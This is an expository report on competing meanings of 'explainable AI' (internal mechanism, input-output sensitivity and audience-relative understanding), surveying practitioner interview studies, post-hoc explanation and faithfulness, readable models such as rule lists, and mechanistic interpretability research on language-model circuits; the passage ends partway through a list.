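# What "explainable" means in AI: internal mechanism, input-output sensitivity and audience-relative understanding

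## What is being explained, and three answers to what an explanation is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers were pursuing this aim before the term existed. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN, which used hand-written rules to diagnose blood infections, could list the rules behind a given diagnosis. The current field dates from about 2016, when the American defence research agency DARPA began to fund methods for explaining systems that learn from data, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

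People who build, buy and regulate AI use the word "explainable" to mean at least three different things. Some mean that an expert understands an AI system's internal workings. Others mean that someone can show how its outputs change when its inputs change. Still others mean that a particular person can follow an account of it. A system can have one of these properties without the others, so readers learn little from a claim that it is explainable unless the speaker says which one they mean.

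### Trained models and black boxes

The object of explanation is usually a trained model. An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the rules. The textbook chapter *Introduction* gives the example of detecting the word "Alexa" in speech. A microphone delivers roughly 44,000 samples of sound a second, and no programmer can write a rule that reliably determines from those numbers whether somebody said the word. In machine learning, engineers instead write a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. They start with random values, run the program on examples whose right answers they already have, adjust the parameters so that it does better on those examples, and repeat. Once they fix the parameters, the result is a model, which is a function *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the input, *y* the output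 and *θ* the list of parameters.

Some models are small enough to read. Sokol's teaching slides, *Defining Explainability*, give one that computes 0.2 + 0.25*x*₁ + 0.7*x*₄ − 0.2*x*₅ − 0.9*x*₇. For an input with *x*₁ = 0.4, *x*₄ = 1, *x*₅ = 1/2 and *x*₇ = 1/3, the terms are 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.3, which sum to 0.6. A reader can see how much each input added or subtracted. A large neural network is also arithmetic on parameters, but it may have many billions of them, arranged in long chains of operations, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a printout of them about why a particular input led to a particular output.

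Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define a "black box" as a system whose internal workings are opaque to the observer, who can trace its operation only through its inputs and outputs. Following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, they distinguish two sources of opacity. A system may be opaque because it is secret, as when a company keeps a ten-line program to itself, or because it is so complex that even its builders can't understand it with every parameter in view. Sokol and Flach add that opacity comes in degrees and varies with the observer's background knowledge. Afroogh and colleagues likewise treat a model's opacity to its developers, to scientists in the field where it is used, and to lay users as separate matters.

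Researchers now dispute whether the label fits today's largest networks. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the view that networks are tangled, now holds that most of their neurons (the small computing units that make them up) are readable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. They differ over whether networks are too complex for experts to understand. Even if Cammarata is right, companies can still keep their networks secret, and it would do little to help a bank customer who has never heard of a neuron.

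### One decision or the whole model

To judge an explanation, one has to know what it is supposed to explain, which philosophers of science call the explanandum. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives the example of a car's navigation system that leads the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction. The driver wants to know why the fastest route does not stay on the freeway. An account of how the device computes routes in general might not answer that question about one particular route. The paper concludes that there is no single explanation of a system as a whole, only explanations of aspects of it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) is more permissive and lets the explanandum be either an entire system or one aspect, such as a decision procedure or a cleaning routine in a coffee machine.

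Machine learning researchers usually distinguish between local and global explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe local explanation as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a lender rejected one loan application, and global explanation as knowing which patterns are present in general. They suggest that someone who needs a justification for a decision wants a local explanation, while someone looking for bias or doing science wants a global one. Some explanations fall between the two because they concern a pattern of decisions, as when a regulator asks why a lender rejects so many applicants from one district.

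### A refused loan

A small example shows how the three meanings of "explainable" differ. A lender's program takes two inputs for each applicant: whether they have a late payment on record (L) and whether their debt is high (D). Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program refuses the loan only when both are 1.

| Late payment (L) | High debt (D) | Decision | Single changes that would reverse it |
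|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Grant | None |
| 1 | 0 | Grant | Debt becomes high |
| 0 | 1 | Grant | A late payment appears |
| 1 | 1 | Refuse | Late payment goes, or debt falls |

A four-row table can list the program's whole behaviour when its input is two yes-or-no facts. Thirty such facts would need 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion, which is why nobody explains real models by printing the table.

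An applicant with both a late payment and high debt gets a refusal and asks why.

One reply lists the steps the program ran. It read L, which was 1, so it read D, which was also 1, and returned "refuse". If L had been 0, it would have returned "grant" without reading D. This reply depends on how the program was written. Another programmer could have made it add L and D and refuse when the sum reaches 2, or look the pair up in a stored copy of the table. All three versions reach the same decision on any given applicant, but a correct description of one version's steps would be false of the other two.

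Another reply is that removing either the late payment or the high debt would have reversed the refusal. This holds for all three versions of the program because it concerns only the input and output, not the steps between them. A statement that names a change to the input that would have changed the output is a counterfactual explanation. Because it describes only the program, the applicant may not be able to make the change it names. Debts can be paid down over some months, but a late payment may stay on file for years whatever the applicant does.

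The remaining reply is whatever account this applicant can understand and use, so its wording depends on the applicant. One person might be told, "We would have accepted either the late payment or the debt, but not both, and the debt is the one you can change." An applicant who reads no English needs the reply in another language, and the lender's auditor would rather have the rule itself. Bohlender and Köhl make the same point with the navigation system. Suppose the system chose the detour because of a traffic message about an accident. The log of incoming messages contains that information and may well satisfy an engineer, but the average driver would get nothing from the log and would immediately understand a symbol on the map.

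### Three definitions

Each of these replies goes with a definition of what it is for a model to be explainable.

- The mechanism definition: a model is explainable if someone understands the internal steps by which it computes its outputs.
- The sensitivity definition: a model is explainable if someone can show how its outputs change when its inputs change.
- The audience definition: a model is explainable to a given group if someone can bring that group to understand the relevant thing about it.

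An explanation describes how the model works under the mechanism definition, and what would change the result under the sensitivity definition. Under the audience definition, an explanation gets a particular group to understand a particular thing, so we can't judge whether a model is explainable until we specify both the group and what it should understand.

In the loan case, a patient person could satisfy all three in an afternoon, but a small change in the circumstances can make it possible to satisfy one without another. If the lender keeps its code secret but accepts test applications, an outsider who submits four of them can fill in the table and state exactly what would reverse any decision, while knowing nothing about the steps. Sokol and Flach illustrate the same gap with a light switch, using a distinction from earlier research on how people picture the systems they use. Someone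 who knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb has a functional understanding of it. A structural understanding would include the closed circuit and the current heating the filament, and it would apply to other circuits.

If the lender then publishes the code, any programmer can follow the steps, so the program meets the mechanism definition. It still fails the audience definition for applicants who cannot read code. It may not meet the sensitivity definition either. The steps of a two-line program show which changes would matter, but if a program has thirty inputs and many interacting conditions, a person could understand every line and still need a long search to find the smallest change that would have turned a particular refusal into an acceptance.

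An audience can also reach a useful understanding without being given the steps that produced an output or the changes that would reverse it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a diagnostic model that supports its output by showing the doctor similar cases. The doctor can use these cases, but they don't teach her how the model works. Lipton notes that people similarly explain their actions to one another by giving reasons that are unlikely to describe how their brains work. People disagree about how far such accounts count as explanations. Someone who holds the mechanism definition would say that the doctor has received helpful evidence but no explanation of the model.

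There is no agreed difference between "explainability" and "interpretability". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds some authors separating them and others treating them as synonyms. From here on, this report uses "explainability" for both and names the intended definition each time, except when discussing an author's own usage.

### Post-hoc explanation and faithfulness

There are two broad ways to explain a model. One is to build it so that people can read it, as with the loan program or Sokol's short sum. The other is to train whatever model performs best and then apply a separate method to explain it, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build a readable version of many modern systems, including large language models. For those systems, post-hoc methods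 are often the only tools available.

A separate account of a model can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model does or computes. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that post-hoc methods put faithfulness at risk because the explanation may not follow the true rationale of the prediction. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), describes a common form of post-hoc explanation in which a second model is meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. Her example is a one-sentence summary of a credit model: people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan.

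A rule that matches most of a program's behaviour can still mislead. Suppose an analyst who cannot see inside the loan program summarises it as "refuse anyone with a late payment". The rule is right in three of the four rows of the table and wrong only for applicants with a late payment and low debt. If two applicants in a hundred are in that group, the rule matches the program's decisions 98 per cent of the time. Yet it wrongly implies that an applicant refused with a late payment and high debt could not change the decision by paying down her debt.

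The words "does or computes" in the definition of faithfulness also cover two standards, one stricter than the other. The rule "refuse when L + D is at least 2" agrees with the program in every row, so it is perfectly faithful to what the program does. But if the program reads L first and stops when it finds 0, the rule is unfaithful to what the program computes, because the program never adds L and D. Afroogh and colleagues argue against post-hoc explanation in general. They reason that a second model completely faithful to the black box would show that the box had never needed explaining, so any second model worth having must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is sound under the strict standard, which requires the second model to share the original's mechanisms and variables. It is weaker under the loose standard, because a rule that reproduced every output would give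 someone with a question about sensitivity all she needed without revealing how the black box works.

A faithful explanation does not guarantee understanding. The navigation system's message log, for example, is faithful but useless to most drivers. Bohlender and Köhl worry more about the opposite failure, in which a made-up story leaves people feeling that they have understood. They insist that the listener must really understand, and that a faithful explanation must carry true information about the explanandum. This requirement is hard to check. They suggest looking at what people can do afterwards, such as whether an engineer can now find and repair a bug, but concede that simply handing over the repair produces the same result without any understanding.

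Researchers noticed early that "explainable" and related terms had several meanings. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept". In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) tried to sort the uses by looking at which words appeared near "explain" and its relatives in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016, in computer vision, language processing, neural networks and cognitive science. They knew the method was crude, but they did find differences in usage between the communities. Some papers used the word for probing a system's mechanisms and others for relating an output to a particular input or example.

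Doran and colleagues used this to classify systems. In an opaque system, the user cannot see how inputs lead to outputs. In an interpretable system, the user can study and understand the mathematics that connects them, which is close to the mechanism definition. A comprehensible system outputs words or images along with its answer, and the user works out from these how the answer relates to the input. A system can be both comprehensible and opaque. They illustrate this with a doctor who explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level findings, leaving out how the tests work, but who can outline for a colleague the technical reasoning from symptoms and results to the conclusion.

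Doran and colleagues' classes match the three definitions only loosely. They have no separate class for systems whose outputs people can test by changing the inputs, and their comprehensible systems only have to supply the materials for understanding, whereas the audience definition requires that the audience actually understand. They saw this gap and thought it dangerous that users with different background knowledge could draw different explanations of the same decision from the same words and images. They therefore proposed a further class, "truly explainable" systems, in which an automated reasoner would combine the model's symbols with a store of knowledge about the subject and work out the line of argument, so that users would not have to.

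## How practitioners define explainability when asked

Doran and colleagues studied how conference papers used the word, while other researchers have asked people who build, use or regulate AI systems what it means. None of them seems to have sorted the answers into mechanism, sensitivity and audience. The closest match is a review of earlier research, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025). The review found that some scholars define explainability by a model's inner workings, such as its algorithms and decision rules. Others ask for the reasons behind an output but don't need to see the internals, and a narrower group wants to know which inputs influenced the result. Practitioners give looser answers in interviews, and many describe the purpose of explainability instead of defining it.

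### Fourteen answers

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 people with at least two years' experience of AI projects. The interviewees came from 11 companies, nine of them German, one Swiss and one Nigerian. The researchers recruited eight through their own contacts and six through referrals, and interviewed each by video call for 35 to 55 minutes. They sorted the interviewees' definitions of explainability into four groups: transparency and trust, users' understanding of decisions, insight into the model, and safety and bias.

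These groups cut across the three definitions. The table matches each individual answer, as Habiba and colleagues summarised it, to the closest definition. "Features" are the inputs a model uses, such as a person's income or debt.

| Role | Explainability means | Intended audience | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist, policymaking | Understanding how models make decisions, to address worries about transparency and reliability | End users | Mechanism |
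| Data scientist, car industry | Knowing how the system filtered and reached its results, so as to tell the end user | End users | Mechanism |
| Data scientist, AI supplier | Understanding how the system filtered and reached its results | Technical staff | Mechanism |
| Architect, face recognition | Turning a black box into a white box for practitioners | Technical staff | Mechanism |
| Architect, self-driving cars | Describing what happens inside a black box, and avoiding bias against people | Technical staff | Mechanism, plus a purpose |
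| Data scientist, demand forecasting | Explaining how the model works and what effect features or data have | Technical staff | Mechanism and sensitivity |
| AI ethics officer, car industry | Giving extra output that points users to the important parts of the input | End users | Sensitivity |
| Data scientist, online retail | Explaining decisions to business teams, regulators and others | End users | Audience |
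| Data scientist, real estate | Telling non-technical people about the data and changes in it | End users | Audience |
| Data engineer, insurance | Decoding predictions in a user-friendly way | Technical staff | Audience |
| Data scientist, audio | Justifying decisions, informing developers and debugging | Technical staff | None (purpose) |
| Data scientist, car industry | Trusting and explaining features, to avoid trouble with the model | Technical staff | None (purpose) |
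| AI safety expert, car industry | The core of development, including trust, safety and design | End users | None (purpose) |
| Data manager, AI supplier | Establishing trust through understanding and transparency, and explaining the training data | Both | None (purpose) |

Five answers are mainly about how the model works, and a sixth covers both how it works and how its inputs affect its output. Only the ethics officer discusses inputs alone. Three people define explainability by who has to understand the explanation, and four by what the explanation should achieve.

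Several of these placements are debatable. The data scientist who wants to know how the system reached its results "so as to tell the end user" could also go under the audience definition. The table's wording is the researchers' summary, and summarising can change the meaning. The data scientist in policymaking appears here as wanting to understand how models decide, but in the interview he or she called explainability "a requirement for general acceptability of a system", which is a purpose. Habiba and colleagues' groups also differ slightly between their text and their table. In the text, only the self-driving architect defines explainability by safety and bias, but the table puts the data manager there too.

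With 14 participants, changing two or three answers would change which definition is most common, so this isn't enough to conclude that practitioners favour the mechanism definition. There is stronger evidence that their definitions vary, because the participants gave answers of every kind even though they do similar work and some referred others to the study.

### Outputs and internals

A more recent study, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer pattern, though for a different question. Between December 2023 and September 2024, the researchers interviewed 15 people from nine countries who work on software that handles text or speech. They asked each person to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say how the two differ.

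Ten of the 15 practitioners said explainability concerns a model's output and decision, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one of them put it. Ten said interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its internals, regardless of any specific output. Seven said the two words are interchangeable. Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people must have both treated the words as synonyms and tied explainability to outputs.

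On the majority's usage, the loan program with secret code would be explainable but not interpretable. The two architects in Habiba and colleagues' sample would disagree, since for them explaining a black box means opening it. Part of this disagreement may come from the wording of the interviews. Habiba and colleagues asked only what explainability is, while Dhaini and colleagues asked people to distinguish explainability from interpretability. People who have to find a difference may well assign outputs to one word and internals to the other.

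The majority answer is also vaguer than the sensitivity definition. The themes Dhaini and colleagues heard most often under "explainability" were a particular prediction, why the model made it, and explaining the model to the end user. An explanation under any of the three definitions could answer why the model made a prediction. The answers about internals are imprecise too. One interviewee's example of interpretability was understanding "how model's weights are updated". Weights are parameters that engineers update during training, so this interviewee was describing how a model is produced, whereas the mechanism definition concerns how a finished model computes an output.

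Specialists elsewhere make the same distinction. For *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed six experts on explainable AI about health apps in Bangladesh. The experts used "interpretability" for understanding how a model functions and "explainability" for understanding why it gave a certain output. One researcher sorted their responses into themes, and no second person independently checked the sorting. Some specialists seem to follow this convention, but it is far from settled. In interviews with designers and developers for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), participants conflated explainability with "transparency" rather than with "interpretability".

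Dhaini and colleagues invited 94 experts, of whom 14 accepted, and recruited one more through a referral. Those who accepted probably care more about the subject than most of their colleagues do, and the researchers caution against generalising from the percentages. Small samples are normal in this research. Even the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues reports its main results for only 34 people.

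### Definitions by purpose

Practitioners were defining explainability by its uses by 2020. *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"* (Brennen, 2020) reports on nine months of research with people in government and industry, consisting of 40 interviews and two focus groups. Brennen found that inconsistent terminology was hindering discussion, and that people wanted explainable AI for several distinct uses, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. These uses involve different people and probably need different explanations, and the tools available at the time served some uses better than others.

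The same year, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, civil society groups and universities, tried to get people to agree on a definition. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day workshop with 33 participants from five countries: 15 machine learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. The organisers put them in mixed groups of five or six and asked each group for a consensus definition of explainability. The paper includes three of these definitions.

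One definition was that explainability gives people a summarised sense of how a model works, so that they can check whether it serves its intended purpose. This is a mild form of the mechanism definition, since it requires only a summary of the workings. Another group said that explainability is always for a particular person in a specific context with a chosen goal, and that it should bring that person's mental picture of the model closer to the model's behaviour. This is nearly the same as the audience definition, but it usefully adds that the person has to understand how the model behaves.

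The remaining group defined explainability as letting people and models make better decisions together than either could alone. This fits none of the three definitions. A diagnostic model might meet it just by reporting its confidence, because a doctor could then overrule the model when its confidence is low. But a model whose every step the doctor understood would not meet it if that understanding never changed a decision.

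Defining explainability by a purpose has some merit because it gives people a way to tell whether an explanation has worked, as in Bohlender and Köhl's test of whether an engineer can now repair a bug. But a purpose doesn't determine what kind of explanation to provide, or even whether to provide one. An engineer might find the bug by reading the system's steps or by altering its inputs. Trust is a worse guide, because people can come to trust a system without learning anything about it. One expert interviewed by Islam and colleagues observed that users trust advice that a doctor appears to endorse: "doctor said it, so people trust it." A lender could likewise win an applicant's trust with a friendly branch manager without telling her anything about the loan program.

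Practitioners also differ over which purpose comes first. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 builders of AI systems and interviewed seven more for the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*. They asked about transparency, which they treat as broader than explainability. Their respondents worked on it mainly to debug models and make them more accurate, and cited legal compliance and audits least. In Dhaini and colleagues' newer interviews, most people cited justifying a model's results and winning users' trust. This difference is weak evidence of a shift over time, whether from new regulation or another cause, because the two groups worked on different systems and answered different questions, and only 19 of Mozilla's respondents finished its 48-question survey.

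### The tools people use, and who sees the results

The methods practitioners use also indicate what they mean by explainability, and most fit the sensitivity definition. LIME and SHAP come up most often. Given a text, for example, these tools change or remove words, measure how the model's prediction changes, and give each word a score, called a feature attribution, for its contribution. All 15 of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees had used methods that alter the input, and 11 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

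One reason for the dissatisfaction may be that people want one kind of explanation and have tools for another. In Habiba and colleagues' study, the data scientist who defined explainability as understanding how the system reached its results used Shapley values, the scores on which SHAP is based. Such scores can show that a late payment and high debt both counted towards a refusal, but not which of the three versions of the loan program produced it. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found the same shortage. When discussing tools for examining neural networks, most practitioners wanted better help with understanding the mechanism by which a model makes its predictions.

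Many practitioners did not understand how the tools they used to explain models worked. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people in healthcare and policy who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but none understood the inner workings of any other method.

Explanations rarely reach the people whom a decision affects. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Most explanations went to engineers, who used them to debug the model. Of the eight selected uses the paper lists, five served engineers and three served loan officers, insurance risk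 analysts and content moderators, but none served borrowers, policyholders or people whose posts moderators had removed.

Organisations had practical reasons for this. Explanations often clashed with what subject experts believed, some took too long to compute while a user waited, and some risked leaking private data. Several financial firms wanted to see how small changes to an input would alter the output, but they wanted this for internal audits, where an unexpectedly large change would be a sign of an unstable model. Most of the organisations already using these tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, so they had probably thought about explanation more than the average company, which may have shown customers even less.

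Later interviews gave similar results. Only one of the 42 practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reported using explanations in a live product to increase trust. Others said that people without a background in machine learning struggled to interpret the tools' output.

Telling developers to write for lay readers does not solve this by itself. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers worked under a policy that required explanations to be clear and accessible to end users. The researchers judged 88 per cent of the solutions likely to be incomprehensible to anyone without machine learning expertise. Some developers tried plain language, but used it to describe technical ideas such as feature importance, which patients probably did not need to know about.

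### Whether a person's job predicts the answer

Habiba and colleagues argue that practitioners' roles influence their definitions, but the study's data support this only weakly. Of the eight data scientists in the table, three gave mechanism definitions, one combined mechanism with sensitivity, two gave audience definitions and two named purposes. Both architects spoke of getting inside a black box, which might be a pattern or chance. Every other job was held by only one participant.

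People's roles seem to affect what they want from an explanation. Hong and colleagues distinguish three roles. Builders design and maintain models. "Breakers", such as doctors, product managers and auditors, check a model without necessarily being experts in machine learning. Consumers act on its output. A data scientist in healthcare told them that explaining a prediction may not satisfy doctors, who would rather know which aspects of a patient they could change. A bank's head of AI said that staff need a justification to give customers whose loans the bank has refused. Hong and colleagues concluded that people in different roles negotiate what counts as interpretable during a project. The negotiation can start early. One builder described choosing the features as the first step towards an interpretable model "even though we don't have any model yet".

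However, 17 of the 22 participants described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers, so Hong and colleagues' findings about consumers largely reflect what builders believe about them.

One policymaker at the Partnership on AI workshop called the technical community's definition of explainable machine learning "unsettling", complaining that engineers expose a model's inner workings without a clear objective. Bhatt and colleagues add that this leaves out what is being explained, to whom and why. Someone who holds the audience definition would make the same objection to the mechanism definition. However, this is the view of one policymaker out of nine, and because the groups were mixed, we can't tell from their definitions whether engineers and policymakers would have given different definitions if asked separately.

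Official documents show a similar division over aims. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman compares three of them. A survey published by an engineers' institute lists controlling and improving a system among the goals of explainable AI. An overview of DARPA's programme says users should know when a system will succeed and how it will behave in future. A briefing from Britain's Royal Society emphasises guarding against bias and giving individuals some say in decisions. Newman's comparison uses only one document for each field, and all three state goals. Whether an engineer and a regulator want the same thing from an explanation doesn't show whether they agree on what an explanation is.

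Dhaini and colleagues found that practitioners in industry used simpler and more consistent terms than academics did. The comparison rests on very few academics, five by one count in the paper and six by another.

People who don't work in AI may not have a definition. Islam and colleagues surveyed 137 users of health apps in Bangladesh, most of them undergraduates. Although 129 said they were familiar with AI, only 54 recognised the term "explainable AI". Still, some wanted to know how an app had reached its conclusion, and others wanted the medical studies behind its advice or a doctor to confirm it. A study or a doctor's opinion could give a patient good reason to follow the advice even if the app had used neither to produce it.

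## Explainability as understanding the model's internal workings

Under the mechanism definition, a medical study that supports a health app's advice does not explain the app, because it leaves out the steps the app took to reach that advice. Supporters of this definition disagree about what it takes to understand such steps, and nobody yet understands them for an entire large language model.

### Three kinds of transparency

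Lipton lists three things people may mean by calling a model transparent. One is simulatability, which means that a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The loan program easily meets this standard because it makes at most two checks.

Another is decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. For example, each step in a decision tree might be a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A short formula whose inputs have labels such as "variable 17" fails this test even though anyone could compute it. Lipton warns that intuitive meanings can also mislead. A linear model of flu risk multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending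 on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

Lipton's remaining kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of how a model is produced, so it can't satisfy the mechanism definition by itself.

Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common belief that linear models and decision trees are transparent while neural networks are not. For example, a tree that asks 20 questions about each case can have 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million. A person could follow one case through the tree but could never take in the whole tree. A linear model with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 multiplications for each prediction. A neural network with two inputs, one layer of three neurons and one output has only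 13 parameters, so someone with a calculator could run it in a few minutes. If transparency means simulatability, this small network is more transparent than the deep tree or the wide linear model. It may be less decomposable, because each question in the tree has a plain meaning and the neurons may not.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this scheme to classify the 16 readable methods it benchmarks on 216 datasets. It puts decision trees under simulatability, linear regression under decomposability, and a method that copies the answers of the most similar past cases under algorithmic transparency. But if Lipton is right, a label for a whole family of models can only be a rough guide, because whether anyone can simulate a tree depends on its size.

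### Models built to be readable

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can read, and not explain black boxes afterwards. Her best-known example predicts whether someone leaving jail will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
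3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. There are an enormous number of possible lists, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them, and it found the best one in under a minute.

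Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The list uses three facts, which defendants can check themselves, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

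Rudin's strongest argument for caring about internal steps also comes from COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, included race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely match one that never receives it. The statement "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could therefore fit the predictions but misdescribe how they were computed. Since the owner keeps the tool secret, Rudin can only say that COMPAS may well ignore race. Her objection concerns only whether the computation uses race, and a model that ignores race can still treat racial groups very differently.

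Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as ages and debts. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1 per cent on fixed data. Interpreting the results and correcting the data produced larger gains. Readable models do have a drawback, since Billa and colleagues found that methods that aim for small, sparse models took significantly longer to train. Nobody knows how to build large language models in readable form, so anyone who wants to meet the mechanism definition for these models has to study the network after training or change how it is trained.

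### Finding the steps inside a trained network

When a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the network hard to interpret one neuron at a time. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation, often spread over many neurons, that correspond to a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition that changing a feature must change the behaviour associated with its concept. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour.

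One of the best-understood circuits continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a language model should predict C. In a small two-layer model, one component copies information about each item to the position after it, so C's position carries information about B. When the model reaches the second B, another component, called an induction head, finds the position carrying that information and predicts the item there, C. Switching off induction heads in this model makes it worse at continuing repeated sequences.

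To measure a part's influence, researchers run the model once normally and once with that part's activations replaced, often with activations from a different input. The part's effect is the first result minus the second. If the model's score for the right answer falls from 8 to 2, the effect is 6 for that input.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a "replacement model" with 30 million features to imitate part of the network, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. They could then draw a graph of which features promoted which others for a single prompt.

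In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph contained a route from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento".

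Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would also produce "Sacramento", but a model that had memorised a separate answer for each city would give the same output. The internal swap is therefore much better evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. The researchers also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results.

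### How much of a model this explains

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The companion paper on methods, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), compares a small 18-layer language model with its replacement model, using prompts on which the original was right but not highly confident. The two models gave the same next word or word fragment half the time. To study one prompt closely, the researchers add error terms that correct for whatever the replacement model gets wrong. In one representative graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms.

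They also checked whether the graphs predicted what happens inside the original model by switching off one feature at a time and measuring the effect on later features. The graph's values and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the graphs reflect real influences, but the discrepancies grew as effects passed through more layers. The method also doesn't explain why the model moves information from one word to another, which is a large part of what a language model does.

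According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Researchers judge a circuit by whether it is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Suppose a model scores 90 on a task. If it scores 63 when researchers neutralise everything outside the circuit, the circuit's sufficiency is 63/90, or 0.7. If it scores 27 when they neutralise the circuit instead, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 27/90, also 0.7. The two scores can differ because networks often have backup routes that take over when the main one fails. Barez and colleagues add that a small circuit is rarely both necessary and sufficient, and that most current methods explain the choice of one word or word fragment at a time, not a long answer.

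These figures measure different things, so we can't combine them into a single percentage for how much of the model researchers understand. If researchers find a circuit that accounts for 80 per cent of one behaviour, they learn little about the thousands of behaviours that nobody has examined.

Some researchers are trying to train networks that are easier to read, which extends Rudin's proposal to language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. On simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar overall error. Removing the few parts in a circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and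 finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. Barez and colleagues list unstable training and difficulty scaling up as the main drawbacks, so it's unclear whether the most capable models could be built this way.

### Disputes over the word "mechanistic"

Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, but the label does not guarantee that a study has found a mechanism. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of the term:

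- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a network's internals
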